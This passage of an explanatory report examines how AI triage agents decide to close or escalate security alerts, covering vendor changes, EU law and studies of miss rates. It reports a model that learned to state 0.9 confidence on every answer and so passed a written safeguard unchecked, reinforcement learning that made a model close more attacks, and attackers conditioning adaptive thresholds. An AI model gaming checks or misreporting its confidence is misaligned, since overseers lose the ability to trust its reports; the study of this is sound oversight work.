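Customers had 12 days' warning of the change after the February notice, 41 days after the September notice, and eight days for an earlier set of rules. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) appeared on 28 January, three days after the opt-out period had begun. Microsoft addresses these notices to administrators, so analysts may only notice a shorter queue, and a manager who accepted the old level of risk may hear nothing.

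The wording of a safeguard can also change. In an older description of review mode, Microsoft said that the agent asks for approval before executing a fix. The current description limits this to infrastructure operations. It is unclear whether the product changed or only its description, but a customer who relied on the older text could have expected to approve emails too.

A tuning rule at least has a name and can be turned off, but a new model version can change verdicts without adding anything to the list of rules.

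### Managed services and the customer's own team

Many organisations pay a managed security provider to handle their alerts. The provider may choose the product, write the rule for closing alerts and review what the system escalates. It sees alerts from all its customers, which helps it recognise new attacks. Each customer mostly sees the cases that the provider passes on, and learns about a new threshold only if the contract requires the provider to announce it.

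This arrangement also splits the costs, because the provider pays for reviews and the customer bears the losses from misses. With the earlier figures of $25 per review and $50,000 per miss, a threshold of 0.05% minimizes their combined cost. If the contract makes the provider pay only $2,500 for a miss, the provider saves money by closing any alert with less than a 1% chance of being real, a threshold 20 times higher. Fear of losing the customer gives the provider a reason to lower its threshold, but only to the extent that the customer discovers misses.

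If the customer runs the system itself, both costs fall on the same organisation, though often on different people. A manager who knows what a breach would cost may leave the setting to an administrator who does not. In the US government's incident response guide, Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and that contracts with outside providers spell out each side's responsibilities. They prescribe no numerical threshold, but recommend that organisations define criteria for an incident and declare one when events meet them. The guide is voluntary for private companies.

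### How process plants manage alarm limits

Refineries and chemical plants faced a similar problem earlier. In old control rooms, every alarm needed wiring and panel space, so engineers added few. Digital control systems, which arrived in the 1980s, made alarms almost free to add. Installers set them at 20% and 80% of a sensor's range out of habit, and operators ended up with more alarms than they could follow.

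The industry responded with standards, chiefly the American ISA-18.2 (2009) and the international IEC 62682, which builds on it. Under these standards, a plant first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what deserves an alarm and who is responsible for the system. A team then reviews each proposed alarm, a step called rationalisation. The team records what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do, how much time the operator has to do it, and why the limit was set at that value. An alarm that requires no action from the operator does not qualify.

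Suppose a tank fills by one percentage point a minute and overflows at 100%. If an operator needs ten minutes to reach and close the valve, the alarm must sound at 90% or earlier. An engineer who later wants to raise the threshold to 95% has to show that five minutes are enough, get authorisation, and update the record. The plant also monitors how often its alarms sound and audits the system periodically.

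A closing gate could have the same kind of record without any new technology. The record might show that the system closes phishing alerts with up to a 0.05% chance of being real, because reviewing an alert costs $25 and missing a real one costs about $50,000. It would also list the manager who accepted those figures, the test that supports them, and whoever must approve a change.

A model update can change what "high confidence" means, whereas a tank level of 90% means the same thing on any properly calibrated sensor. US process safety rules require formal change control for equipment but exempt a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. A new model version is hard to defend as a replacement in kind, even if the vendor calls it a routine upgrade. By this standard, the customer should know about the update in advance and retest the closing rule.

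### What the law fixes

European law is most specific about the notification gate.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others, whether actual or possible | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, notification within 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
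| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | A "major" incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of awareness, update within 72 hours of the first notice, final report a month after the update |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident that the AI system caused or probably caused | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

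Implementing rules set numerical thresholds for some of these triggers. Under NIS2, an incident at a cloud company, managed security provider or one of some other digital businesses is significant if it causes a loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, an incident is major if it affects critical services and meets two further criteria, such as costs above €100,000, more than 10% of a service's clients affected, or more than two hours of downtime in a critical service. A successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss doesn't need a second criterion.

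These thresholds concern the damage an incident does or could do, while the closing gate depends on the probability that an alert is real. The legal deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so wrongly closing an alert usually delays their start. Under the implementing rules for digital businesses, a company is aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty that a significant incident has occurred, and it is expected to assess suspicious events promptly. The rules do not settle whether an agent's mistaken verdict counts as an initial assessment.

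The law also regulates the earlier gates, though only lightly. Article 10 of DORA requires financial companies to define alert thresholds and the criteria that start their incident response. The NIS2 rules for digital businesses require companies to set alarm thresholds where appropriate and to respond to alarms in time. Both let the company choose the values. NIS2 also requires senior management to approve and oversee the security measures, so a board cannot leave the threshold entirely to the IT department.

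If an automated triage system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, Article 12 requires automatic logging. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it blindly, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the organisation identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately.

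Most security triage falls outside these duties. Annex III lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55, which guides the interpretation of the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The recital's examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that restarts a slow web service probably falls outside the duties too, since it doesn't directly protect people or physical infrastructure. The duties could apply to an agent that controls a data centre's fire alarms.

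Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk any AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and ambulances. The Act does not treat a system that closes a hospital's security alerts as high-risk, even though a missed ransomware attack could shut the emergency department.

Even for emergency calls, the duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty is delayed too.

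### What the customer can inspect

Customers can see a lot about individual decisions. Microsoft shows the triage agent's reasoning for each alert as text and as a decision tree, and keeps audit logs. AWS records the steps DevOps Agent takes in a journal that the agent cannot alter afterwards. Google shows a timeline of each investigation and offers an audit log, which the customer has to switch on.

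It is much harder to see how well the threshold works overall. The performance page for Microsoft's triage agent shows daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used. Google's *Monitor Triage and Investigation Agent (TIN) performance with dashboards* lists verdicts, time saved and usage. None of these figures shows whether an agent dismissed a real threat, and a system that closed too many alerts would look fast and productive by both sets of figures. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google's announcement gives no false-positive rates and no detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval.

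AWS's division of responsibilities similarly leaves out whether the agent's conclusions are right. AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure, the agent's built-in tools and the security of the data it retrieves. Customers are responsible for user access, permissions and the trustworthiness of the data they connect.

So it is fair to say that customers control the action gate of a product like DevOps Agent, where a person sees the proposed change and can refuse it. At the closing gate, the customer can choose a rule but often cannot tell what error rate it will produce. The vendor may not know either, because the rate depends on the customer's mix of alerts.

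The law gives some customers more leverage. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions and to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. An ambulance service will be able to rely on these requirements, but a security team generally won't. If a service supports a critical or important function at a bank, DORA requires the contract to give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank could use those rights to ask for test results and advance notice of new models.

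Customers without such rights can still check for changes by rerunning old alerts. Google lets users repeat an investigation and lists each run separately. A team that reruns the same 200 closed alerts every month would notice if the verdicts began to shift, but it would still have to find out whether the cause was a new model or newer intelligence about the attackers.

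## How does a learned threshold differ from a written one?

Many thresholds in current products come partly or wholly from data, which makes them harder to read and control than thresholds written by a person. A team may have to work out its own threshold by experiment, rerunning old alerts to see whether the verdicts have shifted. It wouldn't have to if a person had written the threshold down and the system applied it to something stable, such as a count of failed logins.

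### Four kinds of threshold

A **written threshold** is a condition that a person states in a rule, setting or policy. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on cooperating triage agents, lists several, such as two logins more than 500 miles apart with too little time between them to travel that far, or at least three abnormal triggers. An analyst can read such a rule, object that remote-access software makes people appear to be in other cities, and change it.

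A **learned threshold** comes from fitting or training on data. An engineer can fit a numeric cut-off to labelled past cases, or a system can keep adjusting its rules or model as analysts close and escalate alerts. The threshold can also be **implicit**, as when a language model tends to act at some levels of certainty and request human input at others, although nobody chose or recorded the switching point.

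| Kind | Location | Who can read it | Who can change it | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A rule, setting or policy | Anyone with access to the settings | Whoever has the authority to edit it | Same condition, even where it no longer makes sense |
| Fitted to past cases | A number, plus the model that produces the score | Anyone can read the number, but judging it takes the data and the costs behind it | Whoever has labelled cases to refit it | Same number, but the error rate can drift |
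| Adapting to analysts' decisions | Rule text or a model, either of which keeps changing | Analysts can read rule text but not model weights | Analysts, through their everyday decisions | Can catch up once analysts have labelled some, but may lose older detections |
| Implicit in a language model | The model's weights | Nobody, though testers can estimate it | The developer through training, and the customer partly through the prompt | Unknown until someone tests it |

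Products often combine written and learned thresholds. Elastic's written rule closes an alert when the model returns a false-positive verdict with high confidence. That rule depends on a learned threshold, the point at which the model reports high confidence.

### A cut-off fitted to past cases

Bachar and colleagues show how to fit a cut-off for content moderation, where they estimate that an error costs about 1.6 times as much as a review. A language model first classifies whether a post or video breaks a content rule. It can also return "inconclusive", and must then specify whether the evidence or the rule is unclear. A much simpler model then estimates the probability that this answer is right. Its inputs include the language model's probabilities for the possible answers, the gap between the top two, and the language model's stated confidence. If the estimate reaches the cut-off, the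 system accepts the answer. Otherwise, a person reviews the content.

The simpler model is a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small. The researchers trained it on about 800 labelled video examples and 3,500 text examples. To choose the cut-off, they set aside 20% of the training data, tried values between 0.35 and 0.70, and kept the one with the lowest total cost. The best value was consistently near 0.5.

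On English text, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the method sent 148 of about 900 answers to reviewers, compared with 331 for the cheapest single measure of uncertainty. Results were less consistent on short videos in 12 languages, where the method cost as much as using only the top answer's lead over the second for three of the nine language models.

The costs and the formula are public, so a reader can check them, and the formula appears to contain a mistake. When a reviewer catches an error, the formula leaves out the cost of that error and then subtracts it again, which makes review look more valuable than it is. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the cost rule is to trust any answer that is at least 36% likely to be right. The double count raises that threshold to 68%. Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 for GPT-4o-mini, against $127 for trusting every answer.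 At the prices these figures imply, the 148 reviews alone cost about $80, and counting each error once brings the total to roughly $120. The method still does better than the single measures of uncertainty, but only slightly better than trusting every answer.

A correctly fitted cut-off can also become inaccurate over time. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of real files and set its cut-off to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the next eleven months, the classifier still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but in two of those months the same cut-off flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of harmless files. A team that monitored only the quality of the ranking would have missed this rise in false alarms, which reached about six times the intended rate.

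### Thresholds that follow the analysts

Someone has to decide to refit a cut-off, whereas an adaptive system changes as part of its normal work. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes an adaptive system that rewrites its own triage instructions. The instructions are a text document containing principles, a strategy, exceptions and lessons from past cases. A language model drafts them from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate each one. An agent then triages batches of these alerts using the current instructions, and a language model revises the text in response to the agent's mistakes.

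At the end, the system discards every version that missed an alert the analysts had escalated, then picks the most accurate of the rest. If none remain, all alerts go to people. Chen and colleagues rejected a numerical penalty for misses because a single edit to the text can make the miss rate jump, so the penalty is impossible to set sensibly. For one type of alert, concerning password hashes, accuracy on the 100 alerts rose from 22% to 91% with no misses.

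The researchers then tested the finished instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four types from a large company's SOC. The agent escalated every threat for three types and 81% for the fourth, where two competing methods escalated between 49% and 58%. These percentages are based on small numbers of threats. One of the four test sets contained only five, and a system that misses one threat in four would still catch all five about 24% of the time. The test also defines a threat as an alert that analysts escalated, so, like CrowdStrike's test, it cannot detect incidents they missed.

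An analyst can read a written threshold and disagree with a line in it, which is an advantage over one stored in a model's weights. But Chen and colleagues warn that the agent may not apply a rule as its writer intended, so someone still has to test the agent's behaviour.

They also rebuild the instructions from the latest 100 alerts each time instead of adding to the old ones. This avoids the outdated exceptions that hand-written rules tend to collect. For instance, a network address that once signalled an attack stops mattering when the firewall blocks it. But a rare attack may not occur among those 100 alerts, and the new instructions may then not cover it.

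In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) measured how updating a model changes which alerts it flags. They trained a model to score alerts, fixed the cut-off before the test, and then let the model learn from newly labelled alerts. The updates changed how the model scored alerts, so the same written cut-off selected different ones. On a large stream of network alerts, updating raised the share of important alerts flagged from 36.1% to 40.3%. "Important" is the dataset's own label, and not all of these alerts were attacks. Without updates, the model flagged about 5,800 important alerts. With updates, it missed about 2,300 of those and flagged 3,000 others, and false alarms rose by 151%. An organisation that tracked only the overall share would have seen the improvement but not the newly missed alerts or the extra false alarms.

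A safeguard that rejected any update that did worse on earlier labelled alerts prevented these losses. It also prevented the gains. People had to supply 3,550 labels, and every verdict stayed as it would have been with no updates at all. Adaptation worked better on three smaller streams, where it cut false alarms by 10% to 21% and lost at most two detections. (One of these results used the safeguard.)

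The choice of alerts to label also matters. Ndichu and colleagues' system selects alerts for labelling if they score near the cut-off or have the highest scores. It therefore seldom receives a correction when it scores a real attack as clearly harmless.

Attackers can also influence an adaptive threshold. They could trigger harmless alerts of one type until analysts dismiss them out of habit, then use the same technique in a real attack. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to use analysts' decisions for tuning without creating such blind spots, and that vendors keep their tuning logic proprietary.

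### Measuring a threshold nobody wrote

A language model may have no stored cut-off, yet it acts on some of its predictions and escalates others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a way to measure the point at which it switches from acting to escalating. They used records of human decisions and asked models to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. None of these tasks involves incident response, so the numbers may not apply to security alerts, but the method could.

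Each case included a sentence on how accurate a simple rule is in such cases. For a loan, this might be that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the first turn, the model made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates across the stated accuracies and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half of its cases.

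They tested eight models, two from each of four families. The last column of the table applies the cost rule to their results.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite cost |
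| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 reviews |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation in more than half of cases even when the stated accuracy is 100%. A single threshold simplifies the results, because some models' escalation rates went up and down as the stated accuracy rose.

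The prompts in these runs did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself, but the differences matter to anyone who changes models. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept its prompt could go from escalating most predictions below 91% to escalating most below 53%. Model size doesn't predict the direction of the change, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious. At $25 a review and $50,000 a miss, the right threshold for closing an alert was 99.95%, far above every finite threshold in the table.

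The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy and measured each model's escalation rate again. They estimated the accuracy each model implicitly assigned to itself by finding which stated accuracy had previously produced the same rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy.

Averages hide some calibration error because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual average of 78%, but under individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A SOC that pooled phishing, login and malware alerts in one test could miss the same kind of error.

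Overconfidence doesn't predict how often a model escalates. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of the models tested, but it also had one of the two highest thresholds. To predict how many cases a model will escalate, a tester has to measure both its estimate of its own accuracy and its threshold.

### Telling the model what an error costs

An obvious remedy is to state in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that it was four times as bad, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model then chose correctly between implementing and escalating.

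| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change did much alone. More reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less and so acted on too many of them. Bachar and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step reasoning in content moderation raised models' confidence without improving their calibration. Reasoning seems to help this decision mainly when the prompt states a cost. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly in 13% of cases, although its prompt contained the two numbers it had to compare.

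Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that each read the accuracy from the prompt, subtracted it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio, and escalated if the result was above 1. With a stated accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 4, for example, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should implement its prediction. The trained model made almost no mistakes on any of the four tasks, including film preferences, which the researchers had left out of training.

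Removing the sentence about accuracy again lowered the model's score from 100% to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At most cost ratios, this still led to the right choice. For example, if an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any accuracy in the invented range leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, at the lower edge of that range, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

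The training in effect gave the model a written rule, which works as long as somebody supplies the probability. For security alerts, somebody would have to tell the model, for example, that "of the last 5,000 alerts like this one, two were real incidents". Few organisations have such a figure, because they rarely learn whether the alerts they close were real incidents.

### A reward that favours closing

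Fine-tuning on worked answers shows a model which decision to make. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own decisions, and the scores can contain a threshold nobody intended. Canale may have encountered a case of this while training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts from a simulated technology company. The work is a single-author preprint.

The model first learned to reproduce correct verdicts on past alerts through supervised fine-tuning. It then went through a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which it answered each alert eight times and the training made the better-scoring answers more likely. Canale left ten attack types out of the training and tested the model on 83 alerts from four of them, along with 170 alerts from familiar attacks and 159 harmless alerts.

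| Training | Unseen attack types closed | Familiar attack types closed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one epoch | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, two epochs | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One epoch, then GRPO (run 1) | 86% | 34% | 99% |
| One epoch, then GRPO (run 2) | 57% | 14% | 95% |
| One epoch, then GRPO (run 3) | 68% | 17% | 94% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the supervised model | 71% | 17% | 95% |
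| Run 2 with a fivefold penalty for closing an attack | 43% | 14% | 96% |
| Run 3 with a fivefold penalty for closing an attack | 70% | 18% | 96% |

In all six runs, reinforcement learning made the model close more attacks. It closed between 43% and 86% of attacks of unseen types, up from 36%. A second supervised pass through the training examples cut that figure from 36% to 13%, and the model still closed about as many harmless alerts as before.

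The rewards suggest an explanation. For a harmless alert, the model earned 1 point for closing it, nothing for sending it to review, and lost half a point for calling it malicious. For an attack, it earned 1 point for calling it malicious and half a point for sending it to review, and lost 1 point for closing it. Let p be the probability that the alert is an attack. The expected rewards are:

- closing: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p
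- review: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing therefore pays more than review whenever 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which means whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. In terms of the cost rule, the reward treats a miss as only 2.5 times as bad as a review, or $62.50 at $25 a review. Calling the alert malicious earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average, which overtakes review at p = 0.5. So review is the best answer only for alerts with a 40% to 50% chance of being an attack. (The calculation leaves out smaller rewards for citing the right evidence.)

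Canale calls this explanation a hypothesis. It assumes that the model learned the incentive and that the model assigns the lowest probabilities to attacks of unseen types. Nobody can check the second assumption, because the model never outputs a usable probability. Another result complicates the explanation. When the training included all attack types, the model closed 27% of the attack alerts in the test after one supervised epoch, and reinforcement learning reduced that to 16% in the single run Canale tried. The reward may move the model towards the same threshold whether it starts above or below it, but the runs do not establish this. Another reason for caution is that 56 of the 83 alerts from unseen types concerned a single type, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency.

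Canale tested the hypothesis by raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5. Closing then earns 1 − 6p points on average, where p is the probability that the alert is an attack, and is worthwhile only when p is below about 15%. In one run, closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43%, but in the other they rose from 68% to 70%.

Part of the reason is how GRPO uses the rewards. For each alert, it takes the rewards of the eight answers, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. Suppose seven answers send an attack to review and one closes it. With the original penalty, the seven earn 0.5 each and the closure earns −1. The larger penalty changes the −1 to −5, but the spread grows in proportion, so the closure's final value is −2.47 in both cases. The larger penalty has an effect only when the eight answers earn at least three different rewards. In each run, only 18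 to 39 of the 320 alerts produced any learning signal, because all eight answers to each of the others earned the same reward.

The earlier prices imply a threshold of 0.05%, which would require a penalty of about 2,000 points in this scheme. The same division would also cancel that penalty whenever the answers contained only closures and reviews.

Supervised training also made part of a written safeguard in Canale's system ineffective. The safeguard let a model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. Every example in the supervised training gave the confidence as 0.9, so the model learned to state 0.9 on every answer and always passed the confidence check. Only the limit on the risk score still restrained it, although anyone reading the rule would have thought that both checks were working.

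### What each kind does well

The best argument for learned thresholds is that much of what analysts know is hard to write down, such as which servers matter, who travels a lot, and what the nightly backup looks like. Chen and colleagues point out that analysts also differ in their standards and that these standards change with the business, so fixed rules soon become outdated.

Canale's simulation supports the complaint that rules are brittle. Hand-tuned rules found 85% of the attacks of types that existed when the rules were tuned, but only 22% of types added afterwards. A model that learned how to combine warning signals did better than a formula set by hand. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the model found 59% of attacks, compared with 45% for the formula. It still found 59% when its training included only the older attack types. However, the simulator supplied a correct label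 for every attack, and a real SOC has no such record.

The case for written thresholds is more about control than accuracy. A written rule may be wrong for years, but people can find the mistake by reading it, and it changes only when somebody edits it. By contrast, nobody chose to give up 2,300 detections in Ndichu and colleagues' experiment, or to make Canale's model close more attacks. A manager can also connect a written number to a cost and defend it, which is hard to do for a tendency that a model picked up in training.

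An organisation can have a model estimate the probability of an incident and have people write the cut-off. This fails if the probability is meaningless, as with the invented accuracies of the fine-tuned Qwen model and the constant 0.9 from Canale's model. Canale suggests, but did not test, ignoring the confidence that a model writes in its answer and instead calculating one from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, calibrated on alerts kept out of the training. To check the calibration at a cut-off of 99.95%, a team would need the true outcomes of many thousands of closed alerts, since it should expect at most one miss in every 2,000.

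## How many real incidents do AI agents close by mistake?

Organisations rarely learn which of their closed alerts were real incidents, so researchers test triage agents on recorded attacks, where they can label every alert. In two studies from 2026, agents dismissed between 0% and 91% of attack alerts, depending on the model, its instructions and whether it had to find the evidence itself.

### One model, organised in five ways

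Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH from a public dataset of recorded network activity and annotated attacks. They replayed four days of logs into Wazuh, an open-source system that collects logs and raises alerts, and drew a sample of 1,247 alerts. Of these, 225 came from an attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. An agent received one alert at a time and could choose to search for related alerts, follow a user name or network address through the logs, or count how often an event had occurred. It then closed or escalated the alert without seeing the correct answer.

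All the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They differed in how they organised the work:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct uses the result of each search to choose the next, up to five.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and may revise it.
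- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes itself checking questions, answers them and may revise its decision.

The counts in the table follow from the rates and totals that Tsegai and colleagues report.

| Approach | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Miss rate | Review load | Share of closures that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 40.4% | 10.8% | 91.8% |
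| ReAct | 116 | 15 | 51.6% | 9.9% | 89.7% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 3 | 54.2% | 8.5% | 89.3% |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 65 | 51.1% | 14.0% | 89.3% |
| CoVe | 158 | 69 | 70.2% | 10.9% | 85.8% |

The simplest approach did best and still closed 91 attack alerts. CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert and closed 158. The two created almost the same review load for analysts, so a manager who watched only that load could not have told them apart.

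### How 92% of closures can be correct

Direct-Prompt closed 1,112 alerts, of which 1,021 were harmless and 91 came from the attack. About 92% of its closures were correct, but it closed two in five of the attack alerts. A system that closed all 1,247 alerts unread would have been right 82% of the time, because 82% of the alerts were harmless.

The share of wrong closures is the 91 mistakes divided by all the alerts the system closed, most of which were harmless. The miss rate is the same 91 mistakes divided by the 225 attack alerts. The gap between the two figures widens as real incidents become rarer. On the invented day with 20 incidents among 1,000 alerts, a system with Direct-Prompt's error rates would close about eight incidents and 979 harmless alerts, so 99.2% of its closures would be correct. If only one alert in 1,000 were a real incident, 99.96% of its closures would be correct,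 and it would still miss 40% of incidents.

In that last case, accepting a 40% miss rate can cost less than reading every closed alert. Among 10,000 alerts, the system would close about four real incidents, which would cost $200,000 at $50,000 each. Reading all the closed alerts at $25 each would cost about $250,000. A manager needs the miss rate to know how much protection the gate gives and the cost rule to decide whether to pay for more.

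### Why the agents closed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the records of all 6,235 investigations and found that the agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty search may only mean that the agent looked for the wrong thing. For example, someone guessing the names of hidden pages on a website may request each page only once. A search for one exact page name then finds no other requests, even in the middle of a large scan. Across the five approaches, agents that had found no records closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts. Those closures were right 81.6% of the time, almost exactly the rate for closing every alert unread, so on average an empty search was almost no help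 in deciding whether an alert was harmless.

ReAct seems to have missed more attacks than Direct-Prompt mainly because its searches so often found nothing. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. The attacks with empty searches may also have been harder to recognise, but this comparison suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the misses.

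Self-review made the agent's decisions worse overall. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes but turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. CoVe corrected 25 and broke 132. Self-Refine raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65, while CoVe reduced the number of attack alerts escalated from 121 to 67, so a second look by the same model didn't reliably make it more cautious. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

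The agents also did not consistently search more before closing an alert than before escalating one. Depending on the approach, they made 0.86 to 1.25 times as many searches before closing. With four of the five approaches, they found fewer records before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Some of this gap may arise because finding something suspicious leads to escalation. Still, people may never look at an alert again once it is closed, so agents ought to search more thoroughly before closing than before escalating.

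The approaches missed different attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one approach, and all five closed the same 879 harmless alerts. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five did would therefore have given a miss rate of 11.6% and a review load of 27.4%.

### A stricter standard for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to counter these habits. The language model takes three separate roles, while an ordinary program runs the searches and records the results in a log that nobody can overwrite.

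1. The Strategist gathers evidence, with up to five searches per round, and must commit to a verdict that cites entries in the log.
2. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important gaps.
3. The Judge decides, or orders another round and names the missing evidence. There are at most three rounds.

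The standards of evidence for escalating and closing an incident are deliberately different. The Judge needs concrete signs of malicious activity to escalate. It can close an incident only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a search complete enough to justify closure, and finding nothing isn't sufficient by itself.

In one investigation, a user logged in to her mailbox seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack, reasoning that no person logs in that often. The Adversary objected that mail programs often reconnect and that the log contained no failed logins and no logins from outside. The Judge closed the alert, which was harmless.

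On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed seven attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones, for a miss rate of 3.1% and a review load of 18.4%. Its load was higher than that of the simpler approaches mainly because it escalated more real attacks. Even a perfect system would have escalated 18.0% of the alerts. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly the same as CoVe.

The drop in misses probably did not come from dividing the work among roles. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with some roles removed, on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attack alerts. The Strategist working alone missed four attacks, the same number as the full system. Adding the other roles reduced false alarms from five to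 one and increased the amount of text processed more than fivefold.

So most of the improvement was already there in the Strategist, and its instructions may explain much of it. They tell the model to treat closing as the riskier decision and to try other searches when one comes back empty. They say that the alert itself may be the only evidence of a scan, and that traces of an attacker's tool are reason enough to escalate. This advice suits the test well, because 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning. The researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. Their ablations remove roles but not instructions, so they don't show how much the advice contributed.

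The underlying model also affects how many real incidents an agent closes by mistake. Tsegai and colleagues tested the complete AIDA system on the same 300 alerts with each of five models whose weights are publicly available.

| Model | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
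| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

Every model received the same statement that a missed attack is "substantially" worse than a needless escalation. Gemma escalated every attack but also raised 31 false alarms, while GPT-OSS, about four times its size, closed 39% of the attacks. Canale's small model varied similarly, closing between 2% and 86% of attacks depending on its training and the type of attack. A product's miss rate measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to its miss rate after the model changes.

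### Two detection rules would do as well

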